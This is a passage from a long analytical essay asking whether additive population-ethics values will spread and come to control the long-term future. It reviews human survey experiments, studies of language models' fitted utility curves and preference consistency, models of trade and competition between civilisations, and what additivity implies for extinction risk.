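On average, participants thought an extra thousand people at +10 made a civilisation worse and an extra thousand at −10 made it better. No plausible additive rule gives both answers, because it would have to count a life at +10 as bad and a life at −10 as good. Participants seem to have judged the extra people by comparing them with people they would never meet.

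When Caviola and colleagues asked in general terms, participants said it was good for new happy people to exist even if they were less happy than the current average, and bad for new unhappy people to exist even if they were less unhappy than average. So participants didn't endorse favouring averages as a principle. About three in ten favoured totals on the general question but averages on the specific ones.

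In another experiment, participants thought that adding one extremely happy person improved a world, but they rated the improvement as larger if the world was otherwise empty than if it already contained ten billion people in a neutral state. The two improvements are equal on the total view. The result fits averaging better, although some participants may have been rating how noticeable the change was.

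### What a prompt to reflect changed

The last table also shows the effect of reflection. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their first gut reaction and others to "think long and hard about the answer". Reflection moved every average towards the total view. The overall mean rose from 3.33 to 3.91 for happy populations and from 2.73 to 3.03 for unhappy ones.

An earlier experiment with 461 people had a similar result. It compared 1,000 people at +100 with various larger and less happy populations.

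- For 100,000 people at +70, reflection raised the mean answer from 3.51 to 4.21, which turned a slight preference for the smaller population into a slight preference for the larger one.
- For a billion people at +50, it raised the mean from 2.91 to 3.55, so participants still preferred the thousand happier people.

These effects are small. In both experiments, the instruction to reflect or answer quickly accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. When Caviola and colleagues analysed happy and unhappy populations separately in the later experiment, the change for unhappy populations was no longer statistically significant.

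Reflection also did little to make people respond to numbers. When the larger population grew from 100,000 to a billion people at +50, the mean answer rose by 0.20 among those who answered quickly and by 0.27 among those who reflected. For unhappy populations, the rises were 0.68 and 1.03. If a person's values add up, a billion people should matter ten thousand times as much to them as 100,000, but a seven-point scale can't record a difference that large.

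Every participant was told either to reflect or to answer quickly, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from reflecting and how much from not rushing. Nobody answered twice, so the experiments compared different people and didn't track whether anyone changed their mind. Caviola and colleagues also point out that in most of their questions, comparing averages took one step, while comparing totals required multiplication. They think quick answers might favour totals if totals were easier to see.

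Reading an extra instruction in a short online survey is very different from studying population ethics. *The psychology of population ethics*, the researchers' post about the experiments, says that most people had never thought about these questions before. In the experiment with 461 people, Caviola and colleagues excluded 159 others who couldn't say what a happiness level of zero meant. Most of those excluded thought it meant extreme unhappiness. None of these participants had heard the Egyptology objection, the arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion or the problems with infinite populations, so we don't know how those arguments would have affected their views.

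Academic philosophy is probably the closest thing we have to a long experiment in reflection. Caviola and colleagues say that moral philosophers tend to reject averaging, which fits the direction of their results. But philosophers haven't settled on an alternative, and people who choose to study population ethics may have differed from other people before they started.

### Would long reflection lead everyone to the same values?

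In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People today have done very little moral reflection, so their present agreement may not last.

Much of that agreement concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. It could disappear once people have plenty of both and can pursue their ultimate aims directly. For example, a life designed for maximum pleasure might become uniform bliss with hardly any preferences left. Someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying one's preferences might see little value in it.

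The central argument is about choices that logic and evidence don't settle. Suppose there are no objective moral truths, and each person's ideal values are whatever they would accept after reflecting in the way they think best. People would then have to decide how much to trust intuitions about particular cases, how much to value simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Someone who trusts their intuition about the ancient Egyptians will give up averaging, while someone who trusts their intuition about lives barely worth living may give up adding, and neither could point out a mistake in the other's view.

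Forethought also presents the case for convergence. Some moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts, and some from errors that people would admit if shown them. Advanced AI could correct these mistakes and discover arguments that no human has thought of. It could also simulate millions of years of reflection for each person, from many starting points. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker can discover, people who reflect well should come to agree on them.

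Forethought doubts that this would be enough. People who reason without errors can still start from different values, and many may not want to act on the conclusions of a wiser version of themselves. If the moral truth is strange, people may come to believe it without being motivated by it.

The experiment with equal totals is a small test of whether errors cause disagreement. Only 47% of participants could say that the two civilisations had the same total happiness. But those who got all the arithmetic right also preferred the higher average, so correcting everyone's arithmetic would probably not have changed the result.

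Additive values might become widespread even if Forethought is right that people won't agree closely enough to aim at the same ideal future. Aiming at the same future would require agreement about exactly which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. Two people can disagree about all of that and both have additive values. However, Forethought also lists the mathematical form of any diminishing returns among the questions that reflection may leave open, and that is close to the question of whether values add up.

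### The curve that researchers fitted to lives

Language models can answer thousands of questions like these. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two possible states of the world they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely a model was to choose each one. Their main tests covered 23 models and 500 such states.

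They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the denominator is 1, a model chooses the better outcome about 84% of the time when the averages differ by 1, and about 98% of the time when they differ by 2.

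To study quantities, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a particular country or animals of a particular species. They fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

and report that it often fits very well. On this curve, every doubling adds the same amount. Going from 10 lives to 20 is worth as much as going from a million to two million.

Taken literally, these utilities are far from linear. A model that had them and maximised expected utility would be indifferent between saving 100 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 10,000, although the gamble saves about 5,000 on average. But the curve may partly reflect how reliably models choose. If a model's values were linear but its choices got noisier in proportion to the numbers involved, it would choose 20 lives over 10 about as often as two million over one million. A logarithmic curve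 with constant noise would describe those choices almost equally well.

We could distinguish these possibilities by testing models on gambles. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities for gambles were closer to the expected utilities of the outcomes, which suggests that the fitted utilities measure more than reliability. But they reported this for a general set of outcomes, not separately for numbers of lives. The newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were roughly risk-neutral about small numbers of game tokens, so we shouldn't assume that current models value everything logarithmically.

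The format of the questions also affects the results, because a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with two rating scales, one with a neutral midpoint and one without. GPT-4o rated lives in different countries equally on the scale with a midpoint, and a ranking of countries appeared only on the other scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on other questions about values. When asked for their general preferences, the models answered "equal preference" or "depends" between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

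### Ratings in isolation and side by side

Joint evaluation affects language models too. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how they would feel about winning or losing amounts between £0.20 and £12. They fitted a curve in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the amount raised to the power ρ. The curve is a straight line when ρ is 1 and flattens more quickly at smaller values.

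Nine ordinary models rated each amount in a separate prompt, and all of them gave strongly curved ratings, with ρ between 0.01 and 0.37. Two of them, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts under other conditions.

| What the model could see | ρ | Effect of a tenfold larger amount on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current amount | about 0.16–0.20 | 1.4 to 1.6 times as strong |
| Its own earlier ratings | about 0.34–0.56 | 2.2 to 3.6 times as strong |
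| All the amounts together | about 0.87–0.98 | 7.4 to 9.5 times as strong |

The same model's ratings can be almost insensitive to scale or almost perfectly linear in it, depending on what else is in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg conclude that models construct these ratings when asked rather than looking them up in a fixed function.

The limits of the scale may explain much of the curve. A model shown all the amounts at once can give the largest, £12, the highest rating and rate the others in proportion. A model shown only £12 has no information about what the largest amount will be. To leave room for £1 million on a linear scale, it would have to rate £12 at 0.0006. Marks and Vollberg leave unbounded scales to future research.

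Choices between gambles avoid this problem. Five of the nine models accepted the gamble on at least 94% of the trials in which it had the higher expected value. But no prize was above £12, so these choices can't show whether the models' values are linear or level off at much larger amounts. The experiments also involved only money, so they don't show how a model would value more people.

### How consistent are models' preferences?

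Fitting a curve to a model's values makes sense only if those values are reasonably consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes contained a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), the pattern that makes money pumps possible.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a different test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, each adding more of whatever made the outcome desirable. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model prefers an outcome to an alternative, it should still prefer an improved version of that outcome, so its probability of choosing the outcome should never fall as the outcome improves.

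It often did fall. GPT-5.4 passed in only 41% of cases when it answered without reasoning and 59% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 54% of cases without reasoning and 74% with it, so consistency didn't simply increase with size.

These scores overstate how erratic the models are, because a single fall in any of six steps counts as a failure. If falls are independent, a pass rate of 59% means the probability fell at about one step in twelve. That is still a poor result, since additive values require much more than preferring a better version of the same thing. Ajayi and colleagues also left out outcomes that could improve only in quantity, so their test doesn't measure how consistently models value numbers of beings.

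Other tests of consistency give mixed results. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten models had nearly the same value profiles in English and Chinese, with correlations of at least 0.95. But *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) found contradictions in up to 78% of the answers it compared, even when a model was supposed to apply a single ethical theory throughout. It tested only three fairly small models. Some models also react very strongly to how a question describes consequences. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) included a case about banning a harmful user from social media, where spelling out the consequences moderately shifted people's judgments but completely reversed those of some models.

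### Reflection and impartiality in models

Having a language model reason before it answers is the closest equivalent to prompting a person to reflect. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 more consistent, but Ajayi and colleagues didn't test whether it also made the model's values more additive.

Discussion is another possible equivalent. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in groups of two or three. All six models became more willing to harm one person directly in order to help more people. Human groups shift in the same direction because they become more sensitive to consequences, whereas the models' shift seemed to come from weaker attachment to moral rules or greater impartiality.

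Neither change makes values additive. A person can think that five deaths are exactly five times as bad as one and still refuse to kill one person to save five. Most of the 15 older models that Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Greatest Good Benchmark* strongly endorsed helping strangers impartially, often more than ordinary people do. That doesn't show that the models' values are additive, because someone who judges a world by its average welfare can also be perfectly impartial.

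### Do stated preferences guide behaviour?

A model might choose to save more lives in a questionnaire without working any harder to save them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first measured each model's preferences the way Mazeika and colleagues did. Most of the outcomes were numbers of human or animal lives saved, with the people varying by religion or country and the animals by species. The fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

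The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In each pair of prompts, one said that a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked high if the model's work won, and the other said the same about an outcome it ranked low. Other models judged the work without knowing which prompt had produced it. If stated preferences motivated the models, the work done for the preferred outcome should have been better, but it won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance.

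The models could do better work, since telling them directly how important it was to perform well produced the better piece in about 77% of comparisons. They did worse work when the sponsor would fund a sufficiently harmful cause, and that work won only about 40% of comparisons against work with no stated cause.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a preference will affect what a model does elsewhere. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or better writing may be an unnatural way to pursue a goal. Mazeika and colleagues found a closer connection when models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still stated choices, so neither result gives much reason to think that a logarithmic or linear curve for lives describes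 a goal the model would pursue.

### Distance in space and time

Caviola and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues, and Zhou and Ackerman all varied the number of beings but not how far away the beings were. In the experiment with two groups who would never meet, the groups were always far apart, so we don't know whether participants would have answered differently about neighbours.

The evidence about time is just as limited. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums after delays of up to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which money delayed by time t is worth 1/(1 + kt) as much as money now. Over long periods, this discounts value far less than a constant rate does. If k is 5% a year, money a thousand years away keeps about 2% of its value, while a constant rate of 5% a year leaves less than one part in 10²¹. Mazeika and colleagues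 take the result as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But five years is a short period to base that conclusion on, and a preference about when to receive money needn't apply to when people live.

The comparisons between countries vary where people live, but even a real preference for Japanese lives over American ones could be additive, with a different fixed weight for each country. To test whether a model values regions independently, researchers would have to change what exists in one region and see whether the model's choices about another region change. The experiment with empty and full worlds came close to this with people, but none of these studies did it with language models.

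## Do wealth, trade and competition give additive values more control?

Additive values could come to direct most of the world's resources even if few people or AI systems start out with them, and even if nobody's values change. People may spend more on their additive goals as they get richer. People with such goals may also buy distant resources from others who value those resources less, or save and expand faster than everyone else. Most arguments about this concern values that are linear in resources, which are often but not necessarily additive.

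### What the very rich would buy

Suppose someone divides their wealth between their own consumption, c, and a goal on which they spend a. Their utility is

log(c) + 0.001a,

where log is the natural logarithm. One more unit of consumption adds about 1/c, and one more unit spent on the goal always adds 0.001. Consumption is therefore the better buy until c reaches 1,000, and every unit after that goes to the goal. With wealth of up to 1,000, this person spends nothing on the goal. With a million, they spend 999,000 on it, or 99.9%.

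Their values stay the same throughout, and so does their share of the world's wealth if everyone gets richer at the same rate. The only change is in which of their preferences they spend money on. If they cared much less about the goal, they would still make the switch, but later. With a weight of 0.000001 instead of 0.001, they would start spending on it when their wealth reached one million.

The result depends on the goal being linear. If this person also got diminishing returns from the goal, they might spend the same small share on it however rich they became.

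| Wealth | Share spent on the goal if utility is log(c) + 0.001a | Share if utility is log(c) + 0.001 log(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Forethought concludes that if people deliberately decide how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go towards satisfying the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly. These preferences may be selfish or ideological. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to their own image. The preferences also may not be additive. Someone who wants to own more galactic art installations than a rival can use unlimited resources, but the value of each installation depends on what the rival owns. And someone who valued an empire at the square of its size would eventually outbid someone who valued it linearly.

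Some evidence also suggests that greater wealth does little to increase altruistic spending. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income, assuming they give the same proportion of their wealth as other people with more than $30 million. Within rich countries, wealthier people may even give away a smaller proportion than others.

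However, billionaires reinvest most of their income, and Forethought notes that philanthropy may be 20–50% of what they spend. We can't tell what their savings will eventually pay for. A billionaire who reinvests everything to build the largest possible company may already be pursuing something close to a linear goal, though not an altruistic one. So the 6% figure is better evidence against a very generous future than against one in which linear preferences direct most spending.

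### Trading one galaxy for the rest

Suppose two groups each own half of every one of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. One group wants a good society throughout the Milky Way and cares very little about anywhere else. The other has linear values and doesn't mind where its galaxies are. If the linear group swaps its half of the Milky Way for the other group's half of all the other galaxies, both get nearly all they want.

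The linear group now controls every galaxy but one, though neither group's values have changed. It could do almost as well if it started with only 1% of each galaxy, by trading its share of the Milky Way for the larger group's 99% of every other galaxy. The larger group might refuse if it thought these terms unfair, or if it proved harder to satisfy than it had expected. But if it wants little beyond the Milky Way, it has little reason to refuse.

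Differences in patience allow similar trades. Someone who discounts the future at 5% a year would sell the right to receive a galaxy in a thousand years for almost nothing. Patient people could therefore buy such claims cheaply, long before saving made them rich. Forethought expects most such bargaining to happen before anyone settles the galaxies.

The outcome also depends on how rich people are when they bargain. Suppose the person with utility log(c) + 0.001a owns a claim to 1,000 units of distant resources, which they can use only for their goal. The claim adds 1 to their utility. If they have only 100 units to live on, another 172 would add just as much, so they would sell the claim for as little as 172. Once they own 1,000 units or more, they won't accept less than 1,000. An early bargain would therefore tend to give distant galaxies to the few people who already spend on their linear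 goals, while a later one would divide them among the many more who had started to do so as they got richer.

### Why linear values gain little from each other

Two groups with linear values usually have much less to offer each other. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and another only about wisdom, and each owns half of the galaxies. If they stay apart, each achieves half of what it could with all the galaxies. A society that was both blissful and wise might achieve 90% of the best possible result on both views, in which case they should combine their resources. But if the best way to produce bliss is very specific and leaves no room for wisdom, a compromise might achieve only 1% of the best result on each view. With equal shares, a compromise is worthwhile only if it achieves more than half of the best result on both views.

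Forethought thinks such compromises are unlikely to work between linear views, because each view probably implies a different and very specific best use of matter. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who both care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

Linear groups can still gain from trade if they value resources differently. Suppose two groups each own five spiral galaxies and five elliptical ones. The first group gets 3 units of value from each spiral and 1 from each elliptical, and the second gets 1 from each spiral and 3 from each elliptical. Each group gets 20 units without trade, and 30 if they swap so that the first owns all the spirals and the second all the ellipticals. This 50% gain is far smaller than that of a linear group that starts with 1% of every galaxy and ends up with nearly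 all of them.

So after everyone who is easily satisfied has traded, people with linear preferences would divide most of the universe roughly in proportion to what they brought to the bargain. Forethought roughly guesses that if 1 in N people have altruistic preferences at the time, about 10 in N of those with approximately linear preferences will be altruistic. For example, if one person in a hundred is altruistic, about a tenth of the people with linear preferences would be. If every altruist has linear preferences, the guess implies that about one person in ten has them.

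The guess rests on two opposing considerations. Few people now have cosmic-scale values, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But reflection could give many other people linear values, and wealth could bring out linear preferences they already have. Both would reduce the altruists' share, but only reflection would change anyone's values.

### Saving and expanding

Patient people could also gain control without buying anything from the impatient. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth, but impatient people spend 4% of their wealth each year and patient people spend 1%. If patient people start with 1% of all wealth, they will own half of it after about 157 years.

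Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, found a smaller effect of this kind in Denmark. They measured the patience of about 3,600 middle-aged people by offering them real choices between money sooner and more money later, then looked up their wealth in official records. From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked on average 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth for their age than the least patient third. Patience predicted wealth about as well as education did. Altruism had a small, statistically insignificant association with wealth.

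Patient people might be richer for some other reason, since nobody can assign patience at random. But about three quarters of the association remained after Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 other factors, including income, education and parents' wealth. They also found a similar pattern using survey answers that 2,548 people gave at ages 18 to 21, some three decades before the wealth records. So it is unlikely that wealth simply makes people patient.

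In theory, the effect could go much further. *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences* (2016) describes a conjecture by the economist Frank Ramsey that if people discount the future at different constant rates, only the most patient will end up owning capital. But in the paper's own model, where impatience isn't constant and people respond strategically to each other, everyone ends up with some capital.

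Death is another obstacle. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market where investors with accurate beliefs would eventually drive out the others if everyone lived forever. But they die before they benefit much, and new investors keep arriving. Patient people face a similar problem if their heirs are less patient. AI systems that last for centuries and keep the same goals could avoid it.

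Forethought points out that selection for patience may also have too little time to work. In the example above, patient people would own only about 4% of all wealth after 50 years. If someone divided up the galaxies permanently at that point, patient people would have gained little from saving.

Patience is also different from additivity. An average utilitarian, or someone who wants to found a dynasty, can be as patient as a total utilitarian. Someone with additive values who discounts the future would lose out to more patient people. Selection for patience could therefore remove some additive values and preserve many holistic ones.

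Competition to expand favours linear values more directly. Suppose whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it. A civilisation satisfied with one galaxy has no reason to settle a second, except perhaps for safety. A civilisation with linear values could then get the rest without trading or fighting, because it always has a reason to settle another.

A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy people might still lose to competitors that care only about spreading, which some writers call locusts. But it can expand first and create the people later. The instructions for doing this would be a tiny part of its ships' load. Even if they slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, the ships would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years.

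This strategy works only if the civilisation can defend what it settles once it stops spending everything on growth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a talk on whether good values can compete with locusts. One commenter on the talk guessed that there is about an 80% chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and that leaving locusts unchecked would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%. These numbers are intuitions, but they show how much depends on military technology rather than on anyone's values.

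### Does competition produce friendship?

Competition can also change which values new agents have. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge uses evidence from nature to dispute the common fear that competition among vast numbers of AI systems will eliminate any value that doesn't help an agent acquire resources or copy itself. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single kind has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses.

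Millidge thinks human values have a similar origin. Groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't, so we evolved affection for allies and anger at cheats. Societies then turned these drives into ideals such as justice and duty. If AI systems also have to cooperate, they may develop similar values.

This would require agents to have roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and a memory of how others have behaved. Their computing power must also be limited, because an agent that could work out exactly when cheating would benefit it would have no use for a rule against cheating. Millidge recognises that AI systems may not meet these conditions. For example, an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have fewer opportunities for trade than two people who each want many things.

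Commenters on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* object that a capable AI could cooperate whenever it was useful without valuing friendship for its own sake. This seems right for sufficiently capable agents. Evolution may have given us friendship because our ancestors couldn't calculate the long-term benefits of helping each other, but an AI that can calculate them doesn't need to value friendship in order to cooperate.

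If Millidge is right, though, the resulting values would probably not be additive within a society, because friendship, justice and envy all concern relations between agents. Millidge thinks envy helps to prevent dangerous gaps in power, and it would give agents a reason to oppose anyone taking over most of the galaxies. But these values evolved to govern dealings between agents who meet, so they don't settle whether two societies that never meet should count independently.

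### Which attitudes to risk survive?

Competition may also favour agents who value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Suppose that in every round, an agent can either multiply its resources by 1.1 for certain or toss a fair coin that multiplies them by 2.5 on heads and 0.3 on tails. The gamble multiplies them by 1.4 on average, so a risk-neutral agent whose values are linear in resources takes it every time. But a head and a tail multiply its resources by 0.75. After 100 rounds with equal numbers of heads and tails, the gambler has less than a millionth of its starting resources, while an agent that always took the certain option has almost 14,000 times its starting resources. The gambler has about a 1% chance of having more than the cautious agent after 100 rounds.

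An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its resources would avoid this gamble. This rule is known in finance as the Kelly criterion. *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* describes the same principle in biology, where it can determine which types survive in a changing environment. The paper also notes that the rule is best only for an investor with logarithmic utility. A linear agent could therefore understand this and still take the gamble, because doing so raises its expected resources. It would almost certainly lose control of the future, but it would not have made a mistake by its own standards.

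This selects against risk neutrality, which additive values don't require. The argument also assumes that a single coin toss decides the outcome for all of the gambler's resources. If the gambler had a million colonies and each tossed its own coin, the gambler's total resources would grow by almost exactly 40% in the first round, and it would soon have far more than the cautious agent.

Other models favour bolder investors. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that in a growing economy, the less risk-averse investor survives in the long run. Saving may be part of the reason. In the simple model Epper and colleagues use, people with sharply diminishing returns to consumption want to consume similar amounts throughout their lives. If the interest rate is higher than the rate at which they discount the future, they spend more when young and accumulate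 less.

In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) simulated strategies for choosing between two gambles, with more successful strategies producing more copies of themselves. When 15 strategies competed, the risk-neutral one did best if agents chose carefully, but a risk-seeking one could win if their choices were more random. In 10,000 further simulations, each with 1,000 randomly generated strategies, risk-seeking strategies had the advantage. According to Wu and Pulcu, the winning strategies did better because they tracked differences in expected value more closely and so made fewer poor choices. A strategy's success depended on its expected rewards, so one run of bad luck couldn't ruin it.

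According to *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* (2017), whether evolution favours caution depends on how agents reproduce and how the payoffs from risk are distributed. A competition for galaxies could therefore favour either risk-neutral or cautious civilisations. If each settlement faced independent risks, luck would average out and risk-neutral civilisations would tend to grow fastest. If a single war or failed experiment could destroy everything a civilisation owned, cautious ones would be more likely to survive.

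## How does additivity change what matters about the long-term future?

If value is a sum, how much the future matters depends mostly on how many beings could live in it. Bostrom has estimated that if our descendants settle the stars, there could be at least 10³² lives of a hundred years each, or 10⁵² if those lives are computer simulations. Tarsney and Thomas use these figures to illustrate what they call arguments from astronomical scale. The premise of such an argument is that one problem affects vastly more beings than another, and the conclusion is that we can do vastly more good by working on the first.

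Suppose each of the 10³² lives adds the same amount of value. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion billion is then worth 10¹⁴ expected lives, over ten thousand times the number of people alive today. Additivity alone doesn't establish that this reduction is so valuable. Someone who adds up lives but is cautious about risk might reject a gamble with such a small chance of success, and someone who sets the critical level high enough would regard all those lives as a disaster.

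The argument also assumes that if we avoid extinction now, we will probably keep avoiding it. In Toby Tremlett's online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that the case for focusing on the long term arguably depends on our living in a temporary "time of perils". If humanity instead faces a 1% chance of extinction every century forever, it can expect to last about 100 more centuries. With ten billion people per century, that is 10¹² people rather than 10³².

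### Extinction on the average view

Tarsney and Thomas compare two ways to help. Ten billion people are alive now, with an average welfare of 1. We can either raise their average to 1.5 or prevent a catastrophe, which would allow another 10¹⁷ people to live over the next billion years with an average welfare of 2. The table shows how much better it is to prevent the catastrophe, and how large a gain per living person we should give up to prevent it, when the background population has an average welfare of zero.

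| View and background | Preventing catastrophe, compared with raising present welfare | Gain to give up per living person |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no background | 2 times as good | 1 |
| Average, 10¹³ (past mammals, heavily discounted) | about 4,000 times | about 2,000 |
| Average, 10²⁰ (a thousand alien civilisations) | about 40 million times | about 20 million |
| Total | 40 million times | 20 million |

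With no background population, the future people raise average welfare from 1 to almost 2, while helping the present generation raises it by half a unit. The size of the future hardly matters, so the argument from astronomical scale fails. With a large background population, the argument works again. But if the thousand alien civilisations have an average welfare of 3, the catastrophe would make the world better, because the future people would have lowered the average.

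Averaging doesn't reliably protect the present generation from sacrifice either. Suppose people alive today would have an average welfare of 1.5 if the catastrophe happened. Even with no background population, the average view would justify a loss of up to five million units for each of them to create the future people. The future people outnumber them ten million to one, so even extreme misery today would barely lower the average.

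### Extinction when only existing people count

Even if only existing people count, extinction would be terrible because it would kill all eight billion of them. Reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives in expectation. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill estimated that Americans alone would be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of that size, based on the US government's $10 million value of a statistical life. Tremlett replied that officials designed this figure for much smaller trade-offs. That seems right, but even a tenth of MacAskill's estimate would be over $100 billion.

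So preventing extinction can be urgent without appeal to future generations, but it has no special status. If the same money could save nine million people from malaria, we should spend it on that instead.

The views differ most clearly if everyone becomes infertile but lives out a long and happy life. This loses almost everything on the total view, but may lose very little if only the welfare of existing people counts. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was confident that practically any elected politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe. Another cited a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Existing people may also want humanity to continue. A person-affecting view could count that wish as one of their many interests, but the wish wouldn't become more important if the future could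 be larger.

Views that include the procreation asymmetry can even favour extinction. If one in a million of the 10¹⁷ future people had a life not worth living, there would be 10¹¹ such lives, and the happiness of everyone else would give us no reason to create those happy people.

### How good does the future have to be?

Survival is only part of what matters on an additive view. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it achieves more than half the value of the best one we could realistically hope for. On a linear view, a single superb galaxy provides only one 20-billionth of the best future's value, so a mostly great future would have to use at least half of the reachable galaxies extremely well.

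Forethought argues that the second requirement is as demanding as the first. Value per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed across different uses of matter, meaning that a few uses are worth far more than nearly all the others. Suppose people settle every galaxy but build things only 1% as good per unit of resources as the best alternative. On a linear view, they have lost 99% of the possible value, even if everyone is happy and nobody notices.

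That could happen in many ways. People might fill the universe with blissful machines when friendship and achievement are what matter, or the reverse. They might create happy digital minds that each run for a single task and then shut down. On a critical-level view, lives that short could make the future worse than an empty one.

Forethought illustrates the problem with a model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. The top 0.1% of futures score at least 0.48, and only about 1.6% score at least half that (0.24).

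This result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If all five always rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would score at least half as much as the best one in a thousand. Some correlation seems likely, since a society that thinks carefully about one of these questions may think carefully about the others.

There is also little direct evidence for fat tails. In a survey that Forethought cites, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy, though Forethought doubts that he would have made the trade. These reports concern the intensity of experiences in human brains, so they reveal little about how much value a given amount of matter could produce in other forms.

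Forethought adds that if we are merely unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed, our expected distribution is fat-tailed. This affects where most of the expected value lies, but it doesn't show that the target is probably narrow. If there is an even chance that almost every use of resources is at least half as good as the best, there is an even chance that choosing the wrong use won't lose us most of the value.

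### Survival or improvement?

If the target is narrow, improving the future may matter more than preventing extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, achieves on average 10% of the best feasible value. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while tripling what a surviving humanity achieves would raise it to 24%.

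It may be harder to make improvements last, however. Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of changing a society's values might fade over time. MacAskill replied that this century is more likely to bring lock-in than extinction, for example because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely, or because whoever settles a star system first might be able to defend it forever. Mogensen thought extinction was at least as likely as lock-in. Additivity doesn't help settle this, because the disagreement is about what will happen rather than what is valuable.

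A narrow target also doesn't mean that every future is either superb or nearly worthless. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that focusing exclusively on existential risks (threats to humanity's long-term potential) makes sense only if likely futures divide in that way. It concludes that neither fat tails nor an upper limit on value is an adequate reason to think they do. On a linear view, moving from 10% to 20% of the best future's value is just as valuable as moving from 80% to 90%.

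### Applying a limit to good and bad

A limit on value can make a mostly great future much easier to reach only if it applies to what humanity adds, because many bounded views are nearly linear in practice when the limit applies to the whole universe. If the limit does apply to what humanity adds, the result still depends on whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying it.

Let g be the number of solar systems' worth of good things and b the number of solar systems' worth of bad things that would exactly cancel them on a linear view. Let v(x) = x/(x + 1) when x is positive, and v(−x) = −v(x). One good solar system then achieves half the limit. We can combine good and bad in two ways:

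- **Separately:** v(g) + v(−b)
- **Jointly:** v(g − b)

The table shows what each method implies if humanity can reach 10²² stars. The linear score is a fraction of the best achievable total.

| Future | Linear | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good solar system, nothing else | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
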